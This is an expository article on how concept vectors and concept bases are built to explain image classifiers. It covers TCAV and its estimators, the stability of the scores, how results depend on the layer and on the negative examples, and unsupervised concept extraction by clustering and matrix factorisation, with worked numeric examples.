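# How Concept Bases Are Built for Explaining Neural Networks

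## What concept vectors and concept bases are

Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's behaviour through properties that people can name, such as "striped", "bone spur" or "white wing". The network works only with numbers, so an explanation method must link each property, or concept, to numbers inside the network, usually by giving each concept a vector. The set of these vectors is the concept basis, and different ways of building it can give different explanations of the same prediction. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which take a picture and output a label such as a bird species.

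### Activations, encoder and head

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are the layer's activations for that input. A list of d activations marks a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, so every image has a location in each layer's activation space.

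Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and recorded the output of its last feature stage. For each photograph, that stage produces 768 numbers at each of 49 positions, which form a 7×7 grid over the image. Sharma treated the numbers at each position as a separate vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead join all positions into one long vector, which would have 37,632 entries for the aircraft classifier. A vector in the smaller space can stand for landing gear in one patch of the picture, while a vector in the larger space also carries information about where things are.

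To study one layer, researchers split the network just after it. The part up to the split is the encoder g, which turns an input x into activations h = g(x). The rest is the head f, which turns h into the output, so the whole network computes f(g(x)). Researchers can split the network after any layer, and the choice affects which concepts they find. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found mostly colours and textures in the first layers and more objects and object parts in the last.

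### Why a direction might stand for a concept

The head typically begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in h. Each weighted sum measures how far h extends in the direction defined by the weights. If "striped" corresponds to a single direction, the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a property stored in a curved arrangement would take several layers to extract. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and think that non-linear arrangements are possible but generally inefficient. They describe an activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one property and each x is the strength of that property in the input. The best-known illustration comes from language, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

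This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every property that a network uses has its own direction, and in its weak form, some do. The strong form is false in general. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because any failure can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, property and dataset. One of their cases shows how much the choice of property matters. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. A linear classifier told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but it told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy at one of the middle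 layers. The network had a direction for a stone's owner rather than its colour.

Results for vision models are also mixed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) covers 46 image encoders and ten families of concepts, such as number and age, and reports clear concept directions in nearly every model within one kind of image. These directions did not always carry over to other kinds of image. For example, the step from two to three could have one direction in handwritten digits and another in photographs of hands, so a vector for "three" fitted to digits may not detect three raised fingers. Treating concepts as directions is a modelling choice that often works, but it needs checking for each concept and each kind of image.

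### Reading an activation against a concept vector

The simplest way to measure how strongly a concept is present in an activation h is to project h onto the concept vector v. The dot product h·v is the sum of the products of the matching entries of h and v. Dividing it by the length of v gives the projection, which is how far h extends in the direction of v. For example, if h = (2, 2) and v = (1, 0), the projection is 2.

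Cosine similarity divides by the length of h as well, so only the angle between the two vectors matters. Moving from (2, 2) to (4, 4) doubles the projection on (1, 0) but leaves the cosine at about 0.71. Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by their cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures of chief executives contained suits and ties.

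Both readings take one concept at a time. A third option is to write h as a weighted combination of all the concept vectors and treat the weights as the strengths. The three methods can give very different strengths. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine and mentions the other two as alternatives.

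### What a concept basis is

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) defines a concept basis as a set of k vectors, one for each concept, each with d entries. It adds that the vectors are "not necessarily independent".

That remark distinguishes a concept basis from a basis in linear algebra. In linear algebra, the vectors in a basis must be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and must span the space, meaning that every point is a combination of them. Every point then has exactly one set of coefficients. A concept basis can fail either condition. Raman and colleagues use 112 concepts for bird photographs, and 112 vectors cannot span a space of 768 dimensions, so combinations of them may not fully reproduce an activation. Sharma's method produces 8,192 vectors for the same 768 dimensions, so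 they cannot all be independent.

The definition does not require the vectors to be in the network's activation space. For example, one of the bases that Raman and colleagues study, the label basis, gives each concept a vector with one entry per training image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) use "concept basis" in a narrower sense in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They stack the activations of many images into a matrix A and look for matrices U and V such that A ≈ UVᵀ. V holds the concept vectors and U holds the coefficients, so their basis has to reconstruct the activations at least approximately.

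A small example shows what goes missing along with independence. Take a layer with two numbers and three concept vectors:

- v₁ = (1, 0), for "white"
- v₂ = (0, 1), for "wing"
- v₃ = (1, 1), for "white wing"

Suppose an image produces h = (2, 2). Then h = 2v₁ + 2v₂, so the explanation is "white" and "wing" in equal amounts. But h also equals 2v₃, which makes the explanation "white wing" alone. Infinitely many other explanations are possible, because (2 − t)v₁ + (2 − t)v₂ + tv₃ equals (2, 2) for every t.

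Choosing among them requires a rule. Minimising the number of non-zero coefficients gives 2v₃. Minimising the sum of the squared coefficients gives t = 4/3, which uses all three concepts, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

If the vectors are independent again, the coefficients are unique, but they still depend on the basis because they divide the activation among the concepts it includes. If the basis holds only v₁ and v₃, the coefficients are 0 and 2. The coefficient of "white" is now 0, although the projection of h on v₁ is still 2, because the projection on one concept doesn't depend on the other concepts in the basis.

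The same thing happens at full scale. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different sets of vectors can rebuild the same activations equally well, so the quality of the reconstruction does not show which set is meaningful. Bau and colleagues counted how many distinct labelled concepts matched at least one of the 256 units (single output channels) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. When they rotated the axes of the layer's activation space at random and counted again, they found 80% fewer. The next layer can undo this rotation, so every prediction stays the same.

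Some bases are still better than others. The drop shows that the original axes were special for that layer. One reason, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that applying a non-linear function to each unit separately singles out the units' axes, which can encourage properties to line up with them. Where nothing in the architecture singles out the axes, researchers have to find the useful directions another way.

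### Explaining a finished network or building concepts in

A post-hoc method looks for concept vectors in the activation space of an existing network and leaves the network unchanged. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network during training. In a concept bottleneck model, the standard design of this sort, the encoder outputs a score for each concept and the head receives only those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that uses knee X-rays to predict ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the severity of arthritis from those ten values. Such a network also has concept vectors. Usually, each score comes from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the weights form the concept's vector.

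Kim and colleagues favour post-hoc methods for people who have a working, accurate model and do not want to replace it. Koh and colleagues object that these methods can fail when the network never learned the concept, and that they offer no straightforward way to correct a concept and see the prediction change. Their own approach, however, requires someone to label the training images with concepts.

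*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where concepts come from and how they enter a network. People can specify concepts through labels or descriptions, or an algorithm can discover them, and either can happen with a finished network or a new one. Some methods fall between using a finished network and building a new one. The label-free concept bottleneck model, described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), keeps a trained encoder fixed and fits a concept layer and a new head on top of it. Its explanations therefore apply to the new combination and not necessarily to the original classifier.

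### A short history

Classifiers that predict named attributes first and a label second date back to at least 2009, in work on faces and animals, but networks trained directly on the final label soon overtook them in accuracy. The current line of research began in 2017, when Bau and colleagues matched single units to labelled concepts. Later that year, Kim and colleagues replaced units with directions fitted to user-supplied examples. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), was published in 2018. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the need for labelled examples by clustering the activations of image fragments, and others then turned to matrix factorisation, which splits a table of activations into concept vectors and coefficients. Koh and colleagues revived the attribute-first design in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model. Concept embedding models followed in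 2022, representing each concept with a vector instead of a single score. From 2023, sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few vectors from a large learned set, became a common tool for language models and then for vision. Also in 2023, Fel and colleagues showed that clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders all solve the same problem under different constraints, which is to approximate the table of activations A by a product UVᵀ.

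### Where the vectors should come from

Researchers take four main positions on the source of concept vectors:

- From labelled examples. A person decides what "striped" means by collecting pictures with and without stripes, and the vector separates the two groups. The meaning is fixed in advance.
- From the network's own activations. An algorithm finds recurring patterns and people name them afterwards. This can turn up patterns that nobody thought to label.
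- From joint training. The network learns its concepts and its labels together, so the concepts take part in the prediction and a person can edit them.
- From text. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, puts both in one space, so a sentence such as "a photo of a striped animal" yields a vector with no labelled images at all.

These positions differ on four points, one of which is how to treat concepts that often occur together. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so Raman and colleagues argue that the two concepts should have similar vectors. On the opposite view, a vector for "grey wing" that also responds to tails no longer isolates the concept it is named after.

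Another dispute is about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network computes. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information that a linear classifier can read from the activations and information that the network uses. In the small example, suppose the head subtracts the second number from the first. The output is 0 at h = (2, 2) and still 0 at (3, 3) or (10, 10), so moving along v₃ has no effect. The explanation "white wing" therefore reconstructs the activation perfectly but uses a concept that does not affect the output. With v₁ and v₂ as the basis, the explanation is that "white" and "wing" both affect the output and cancel out.

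Researchers also disagree about the practical value of correcting concepts. A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one at test time and recomputes the label. Whether this raises task accuracy (the share of inputs the network labels correctly) depends on the network and the data, and so does whether a better concept basis helps.

The remaining dispute is over the data. Much of the evidence comes from a few image collections, especially CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues found its concept labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. In their version, every training image of a crow is labelled with the same wing colour, whatever the photograph shows.

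## Fitting concept vectors to labelled examples

Kim and colleagues argue that people should choose the concepts that vectors represent and then test the network for them. For example, a dermatologist who suspects that a skin-cancer classifier reacts to sticking plasters can collect photographs with and without plasters and use them to test whether it does. Kim and colleagues consider this practical because the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned, and someone who knows little about machine learning can pick the pictures. They contrast the approach with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a single prediction. A user who sees bright pixels on one cat's ears cannot tell from the map how much ears matter for cats in general, or use the map to test for a different concept, such as whiskers.

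### From example images to a vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept (the positive examples) and images that do not (the negative examples, often random photographs).
2. Run both sets through the encoder and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier on the activations. It computes w·h + b and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive.
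4. Take the weights w. The classifier's boundary consists of the points where w·h + b = 0, and w is the normal to it, meaning that it points straight across the boundary towards the positive examples. Scaled to length 1, w is the concept activation vector (CAV).

The sets of labelled examples can be small. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. They found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried, which matched earlier visualisations in which a network's typical dumbbell had an arm attached.

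The classifier's accuracy on new images measures how well it can detect the concept from the layer's activations. A separate measurement is needed to determine whether the head uses the concept.

### The TCAV score

Let fₖ(h) be the score that the head gives to class k, before any conversion to probabilities. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image x with activation h, is the rate at which fₖ changes as h moves in the direction of the concept vector v:

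Sₖ(x) = lim (ε→0) [fₖ(h + εv) − fₖ(h)] / ε = ∇fₖ(h)·v

The sensitivity of the class score fₖ to a concept is its directional derivative along the concept vector v. Each entry of the gradient ∇fₖ(h) is the rate at which fₖ changes with the corresponding entry of h, so the sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and v. If the gradient is (3, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score.

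The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity, regardless of how large each sensitivity is. If 80 out of 100 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always favours the class, a score near 0 means it nearly always counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, this test removed a vector for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras.

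They also tested the score on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure separately. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a written caption, and replaced a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its score grew as more captions were replaced. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These results may not carry over to finer distinctions, because a caption and a whole picture are very different concepts.

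### Five ways to compute the vector

Step 3 can use any linear classifier, but different classifiers produce different vectors, and some methods use no classifier. Suppose there are N activations h₁, …, h_N, with label tᵢ = +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean activations of the positive and negative examples.

- A support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice, minimises the average of max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)) plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary contribute nothing to the average.
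- Ridge regression minimises the average of (tᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² plus the same kind of penalty.
- Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))), with or without a penalty.
- The difference of means is simply m₊ − m₋.
- FastCAV, a method from 2025, is m₊ − m, where m is the mean of all N activations.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the difference of means a pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV. They derive it by using linear regression to predict each entry of the activation from the label, whereas ridge regression predicts the label from the activation. The best-fitting slope for each entry is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. If the labels are 0 and 1, the vector of these slopes is exactly m₊ − m₋.

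FastCAV always points in the same direction. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the overall mean is m = (n₊m₊ + n₋m₋)/(n₊ + n₋). Subtracting it from m₊ gives

m₊ − m = [n₋/(n₊ + n₋)] (m₊ − m₋)

The factor in square brackets is a positive number, so the two vectors differ only in length. With 50 positive and 150 negative examples, the FastCAV vector is three quarters as long as the difference of means. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity. Cosine similarities and TCAV scores don't depend on the vector's length, so the two methods give the same results from the same examples.

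The two remaining families are classifier weights and differences of means. Ridge regression connects them, because the direction of its weight vector approaches that of the difference of means, m₊ − m₋, as the penalty λ grows. When λ is small, the two vectors can point in clearly different directions.

### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

For example, a layer might output two numbers, the first responding to stripes and brightness and the second only to brightness. The mean activations of striped and plain pictures differ by (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because brightness affects both.

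The difference of means is (1, 0). A detector can do better by using the second number to estimate the brightness and subtracting that estimate from the first. If the weights are (1, c), the group means are 1 apart for any c, because the second number has the same mean in both groups. The variance within each group is 1 + 1.6c + c², which is smallest at c = −0.8. The best linear detector therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

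Using (1, −0.8) instead of (1, 0) does improve detection. The groups are 1 apart along both directions, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. If the variation is Gaussian and the groups are equally large, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

But adding stripes to a picture moves the activation by (1, 0) on average, without making the picture darker. The best detector, (1, −0.8), includes the −0.8 only to cancel noise. Suppose the head computes the score for the class "zebra" as h₁ + 2h₂. Adding stripes then raises the score by 1 on average, while a step along the best detector lowers it by 0.6. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the best detector, so the two vectors lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

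Pahde and colleagues prove the general version of this for two-dimensional activations with correlated noise. They also show that rescaling the activations distorts classifier weights. If one entry of the activations becomes ten times larger, so does that entry of the difference of means, but the corresponding weight from an unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller.

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so it isolates stripes only if the groups are otherwise alike. If the striped pictures were also brighter, the vector would include brightness too. Researchers disagree about whether vectors for concepts that occur together should overlap in this way.

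### Experiments with known concepts

Pahde and colleagues compared the estimators on real networks, using concepts they could add and remove. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part. For each image, they computed the activation with and without the concept and took the change as the true direction. On all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 classifier, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the SVM weights were. The SVM weights separated the two groups better, as expected from the example above.

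This comparison favours the difference of means almost by construction, because the average of the measured changes is also a difference of two means. Tests that use the vectors are more informative. Each bird class depended on one part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible for two of the three networks, while classifier weights fell short. For the third network, ResNet18, every estimator reached the maximum distance.

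A second test used the vectors to make the networks less sensitive to the concept. It retrained them with an added penalty on (∇fₖ(h)·v)², which helps only if v points in the concept's direction. Before retraining, an attribution method placed 62% of the relevance for VGG16's prediction on the timestamp. Retraining with the difference of means as v reduced this share to 26%, while the best of four classifier-based vectors reduced it to 54%.

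The gains in accuracy were less uniform. Repair with the difference of means raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% when every test picture carried a timestamp, but lowered it from 84% to 76% on clean pictures. With the other vectors, accuracy on the timestamped pictures was at most 60%. On the brightened X-rays, accuracy was 74% after repair with logistic regression and 67% with the difference of means. Such repairs also need labels showing which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that such labels are rarely available in practice.

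*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from models that take both images and text. The study computed vectors for six colours by subtracting the overall mean activation from the mean for each colour, as FastCAV does. It then replaced the part of each activation that lay along one colour's vector with the same amount along another's. On 60 real photographs, the three models reported the new colour in 85%, 88% and 96% of attempts. With vectors from trained classifiers, the rates were 4%, 61% and 4%. The comparison is confounded because those classifiers included an attention step and learned from pictures of several objects, while the means came from pictures of one. Restricting the classifier vectors to the main directions in which they varied raised the 61% to 92%, above the 88% for means in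 that model.

Pahde and colleagues consider classifier weights better than the difference of means for deciding whether an image contains a concept. This applies to a concept bottleneck added to a finished network, because a new head takes the concept scores as input and can compensate for a tilted vector. The evidence favours the difference of means for measuring how adding a concept changes the output.

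### Why more examples may not settle the score

A concept vector depends on which examples are in the two sets. Schnoor and colleagues measure the resulting noise by adding up the variances of the vector's entries. For the difference of means, the covariance matrix of the vector is Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋, where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative sets, and n₊ and n₋ are their sizes. If both sets grow together, the variance falls as 1/N. This analysis builds on 2026 work by Wenkmann and Garreau, who proved a similar rate for logistic regression when only the negative set is random.

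Random negatives are easy to collect, but adding more reduces only the second term of the formula. With 30 positive and 30 negative examples of equal spread, adding any number of negatives can at most halve the variance. The significance test of Kim and colleagues also doesn't measure the variation that comes from the choice of positives, because it draws new negatives for each run but reuses the same positives. Even 500 consistent scores can therefore still reflect a peculiarity of the 30 chosen pictures.

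The TCAV score may remain unstable even when the concept vector is stable, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's estimated sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimate for one image as a Gaussian with mean μ, the true sensitivity, and standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The chance that the estimate is positive is Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is a tenth of σ, more data helps, raising the chance from 84% with 100 examples to 99.9% with 1,000. If μ is zero, the chance is 50% for any N, because the estimate gets closer to zero as N grows but is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

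Averaging over many images may not help, because they all share the same concept vector. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme case. In many classifiers, the head after the last pooling layer computes a single weighted sum per class, fₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ. Its gradient is wₖ for every image, so the sensitivity wₖ·v is the same across the class and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the concept is neutral, the two scores are equally likely.

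The choice of estimator also affects the noise. Aslam and colleagues fitted 30 vectors for each concept and compared SVM weights with the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV. The difference of means gave scores with a lower average standard deviation in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on skin lesions, the average was 0.11, against 0.27 for the SVM. They attribute the SVM's greater variation to its dependence on the few examples nearest the boundary, which change with every new set of negatives.

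One of their tests had a fairly clear right answer. Fewer than 1% of the blonde people in a dataset of celebrity faces wear a necktie, so a network that predicts hair colour would probably treat a necktie as evidence against "blonde". The difference of means gave "necktie" a score of 1 for the non-blonde class at every layer tested. The SVM's scores were mostly similar, but at two layers of the DenseNet-121 network they averaged 0.52 and 0.45, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.34.

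### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

The usual remedy for an unstable score is to split the examples into s batches, fit one vector to each batch and average the s scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV. This leaves fewer examples for each vector, so the individual scores become noisier and their average moves towards 0.5.

The alternative, α-TCAV, fits one vector to all the examples and changes how each image counts. An image with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), whereas in ordinary TCAV it contributes 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. Φ(αS) is close to 1 when S is large and positive, close to 0 when S is large and negative, and 0.5 when S is zero. α sets how steep the transition is. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a very small one gives 0.5 for every image.

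They propose two settings for α. With α = √N/σ, the contribution equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior knowledge about it. An estimate one standard error above zero then counts as 0.84 instead of 1. With α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, the score has the same mean as Multi-TCAV with s batches, and its variance is never larger. In practice σ differs between images, so they divide each image's sensitivity by its own standard error before applying Φ.

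For a single image and a neutral concept, their formulas give the following standard deviations when s = 5:

| Score | Vectors fitted | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 1 | 0.50 |
| Multi-TCAV | 5 | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, matched to Multi-TCAV | 1 | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV, set to give a probability | 1 | 0.29 |

The matched version's variance is about a third lower than Multi-TCAV's. None of the four values depends on N, because both settings of α grow in proportion to √N, which offsets the shrinking noise in the sensitivity. For an exactly neutral concept, the smooth score therefore varies less than the ordinary one but does not settle at 0.5 with more data. Settling there would require a fixed α.

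Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on the CUB bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and a ResNet-18 encoder. They fitted vectors to 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew the examples 250 times for each setting. At every size, the ordinary TCAV score varied most and the matched α-TCAV score varied least. The rank correlation between each smooth score and its conventional counterpart was close to 1, so smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. Smoothing therefore matters mainly for borderline concepts and for anyone who reads the score as a degree of confidence.

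The same experiment revealed an error that smoothing cannot remove. An attribute such as a wing colour is more common in some species than in others, so comparing all birds with it to all birds without it partly compares species. The researchers built a second reference vector by comparing birds within each species and averaging the results, and the two references could give considerably different scores. For some smoothed scores, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly with more examples, as the estimate converged on a direction that partly represented species.

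### How much depends on the layer

A concept vector belongs to one layer, and the same pictures can produce different scores at different layers. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers detected colours well throughout the network but detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. A concept's influence on the output also varied by layer. "Striped" affected the zebra score from early layers on, while the link between ping-pong balls and a particular race grew stronger close to the output.

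Nicolson and colleagues had studied agreement between arbitrary pairs of layers in *Explaining Explainability* (2025). Aslam and colleagues instead compared each late layer with the last pooling layer, where TCAV takes the least computation because a single dot product gives the score for a whole class. They define agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' scores. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on SCDB, a synthetic dataset of geometric shapes, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On ImageNet, they tested the concept "stripes" on several animal classes.

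| Blocks before the pooling layer | SCDB, difference of means | SCDB, SVM | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

They conclude that the pooling layer can usually stand in for the last few layers, since agreement mostly exceeds 0.75. They recommend the difference of means except on ImageNet, where the SVM had higher agreement.

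The first row is weaker evidence than the others because only average pooling, a linear operation, lies between that block and the pooling layer. Pooling therefore turns the difference of means before it into the difference of means after it, and the sensitivity stays the same. Apart from sampling noise, the two layers must agree perfectly, whatever the network has learned. In DenseNet-121, a non-linear function comes before the pooling, and the agreement for the neighbouring layer was only 0.20 on the face dataset. An agreement of 0.20 or 0.24 means the two layers mostly give opposite answers.

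Scores from different layers can disagree without any mistake, because each layer has its own head and a step along "striped" early in the network passes through more non-linear functions than a step near the end. A statement such as "stripes matter for zebras" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer, and a score from the pooling layer is a poor guide to scores at much earlier layers.

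### How much depends on the negative examples

When a concept vector is a difference of means, replacing one set of negatives with another changes the vector by exactly the difference between the two sets' mean activations. If the positive examples are striped animals and the negatives are random photographs, many of them without animals, the vector points partly towards "animal". Using plain-coated animals as the negatives largely removes that component.

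Researchers therefore often choose negatives that resemble the positives. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. In many of the zebra experiments, their vector for "striped" separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so it captures what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. Aslam and colleagues used faces with neckties as positives and faces without them, rather than random pictures, as negatives. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also isolates the concept from the rest of the picture. It uses a segmentation model to find the region that shows, say, a yellow beak, takes regions that show other concepts as negatives, and computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

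The choice of negatives affects what a concept score measures. Random photographs are suited to testing whether patterned animals matter to the zebra class at all, and other textures to testing whether stripes matter more than dots. Two studies that report a score for "striped" may therefore have measured different things if their negatives differ.

### Concepts that no single direction fits

All of these estimators assume that the positive examples lie on one side of the negative ones. Suppose the positive examples' activations form two clusters, around (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the negative examples lie around (0, 0). The difference of means is then zero, and no straight boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones. This could happen with the concept "three" if handwritten digits form one cluster and raised fingers form the other.

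In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions for such cases. They replace the linear classifier with a kernel-based one, which classifies each activation by its similarity to the labelled examples and so can draw a curved boundary. The concept becomes a region of activation space, which can have several separate parts. In the example, the region would surround both clusters and leave out the space between them.

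A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so the TCAV score can't be used. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead compute the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. This measures how often the concept occurs with the class, not how the output responds to the concept. A region also can't be part of a concept basis, which needs one vector per concept. One way to keep the vectors is to split the concept and fit "three as a digit" and "three as fingers" separately, but this requires already knowing how to split it.

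## Finding concept vectors in a network's activations without labels

With labelled examples, researchers can only test concepts they thought of in advance. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may not pick the ones a network relies on. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), looks for concepts in the activations instead. They applied it to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 showed a jersey.

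Methods of this kind need no concept labels, but a pattern in the activations may not match anything a person would recognise.

### One approximation, several constraints

Most of these methods approximate a matrix of activations A by a product UVᵀ. Each row of A is the activation of one image or patch (a small region of an image), V holds the concept vectors, and U holds the coefficients. The methods usually minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and UVᵀ.

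Many sets of k concept vectors work equally well, because replacing U with UR and Vᵀ with R⁻¹Vᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged for any invertible k × k matrix R. The constraints on U and V therefore determine which vectors a method finds.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and the first responds to wheels and the second to windows. A patch showing a wheel has activations (2, 0), a patch showing a window has (0, 2), and a patch showing both has (2, 2). The table shows what three methods return when set to find two concepts.

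| Method | Concept vectors | Coefficients for (2, 0) | Coefficients for (0, 2) | Coefficients for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | (2, 1) and (0, 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Uncentred principal components | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Non-negative factorisation | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

k-means allows only one non-zero coefficient per patch, and that coefficient must be 1. The mixed patch has to join either the wheel or the window, and the vector for its cluster is the average of the two members. In the table it joins the wheel, but joining the window would give an equally small error.

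Principal component analysis (PCA) finds vectors at right angles to each other, chosen so that the first few capture as much of the activations as possible. PCA normally subtracts the mean activation first. Without that step, its vectors are the singular vectors of A. They reproduce all three patches exactly, but one of them, (1, −1), stands for "wheel minus window", which is hard to name. CDISCO (Graziani and colleagues, 2023) starts from singular vectors and refines them by clustering so that each points to a distinct concept.

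Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other out. NMF recovers the wheel and the window as separate concepts. The constraint suits layers that replace negative values with zero, because their activations are never negative.

### From clusters to non-negative factors

ACE uses k-means, and works on one class at a time:

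1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Pad and resize each segment to the network's input size, filling the empty area with grey, and record its activations.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that are small or whose segments come from only a few images.
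5. Use the segments in each remaining cluster as the positive examples for a TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. They chose correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts labelled by people, so ACE's concepts were coherent. People agreed less about what to call them. When asked to describe a concept in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common answer or a synonym.

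ACE discards many segments without measuring what is lost, and its grey filling can affect the activations. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems. Its method, ICE, runs whole images through the network, treats each position in the layer's grid as a separate row of A, and factorises A with NMF. Multiplying U by Vᵀ turns the concepts back into activations that the head can process, so it is possible to measure what the factorisation loses.

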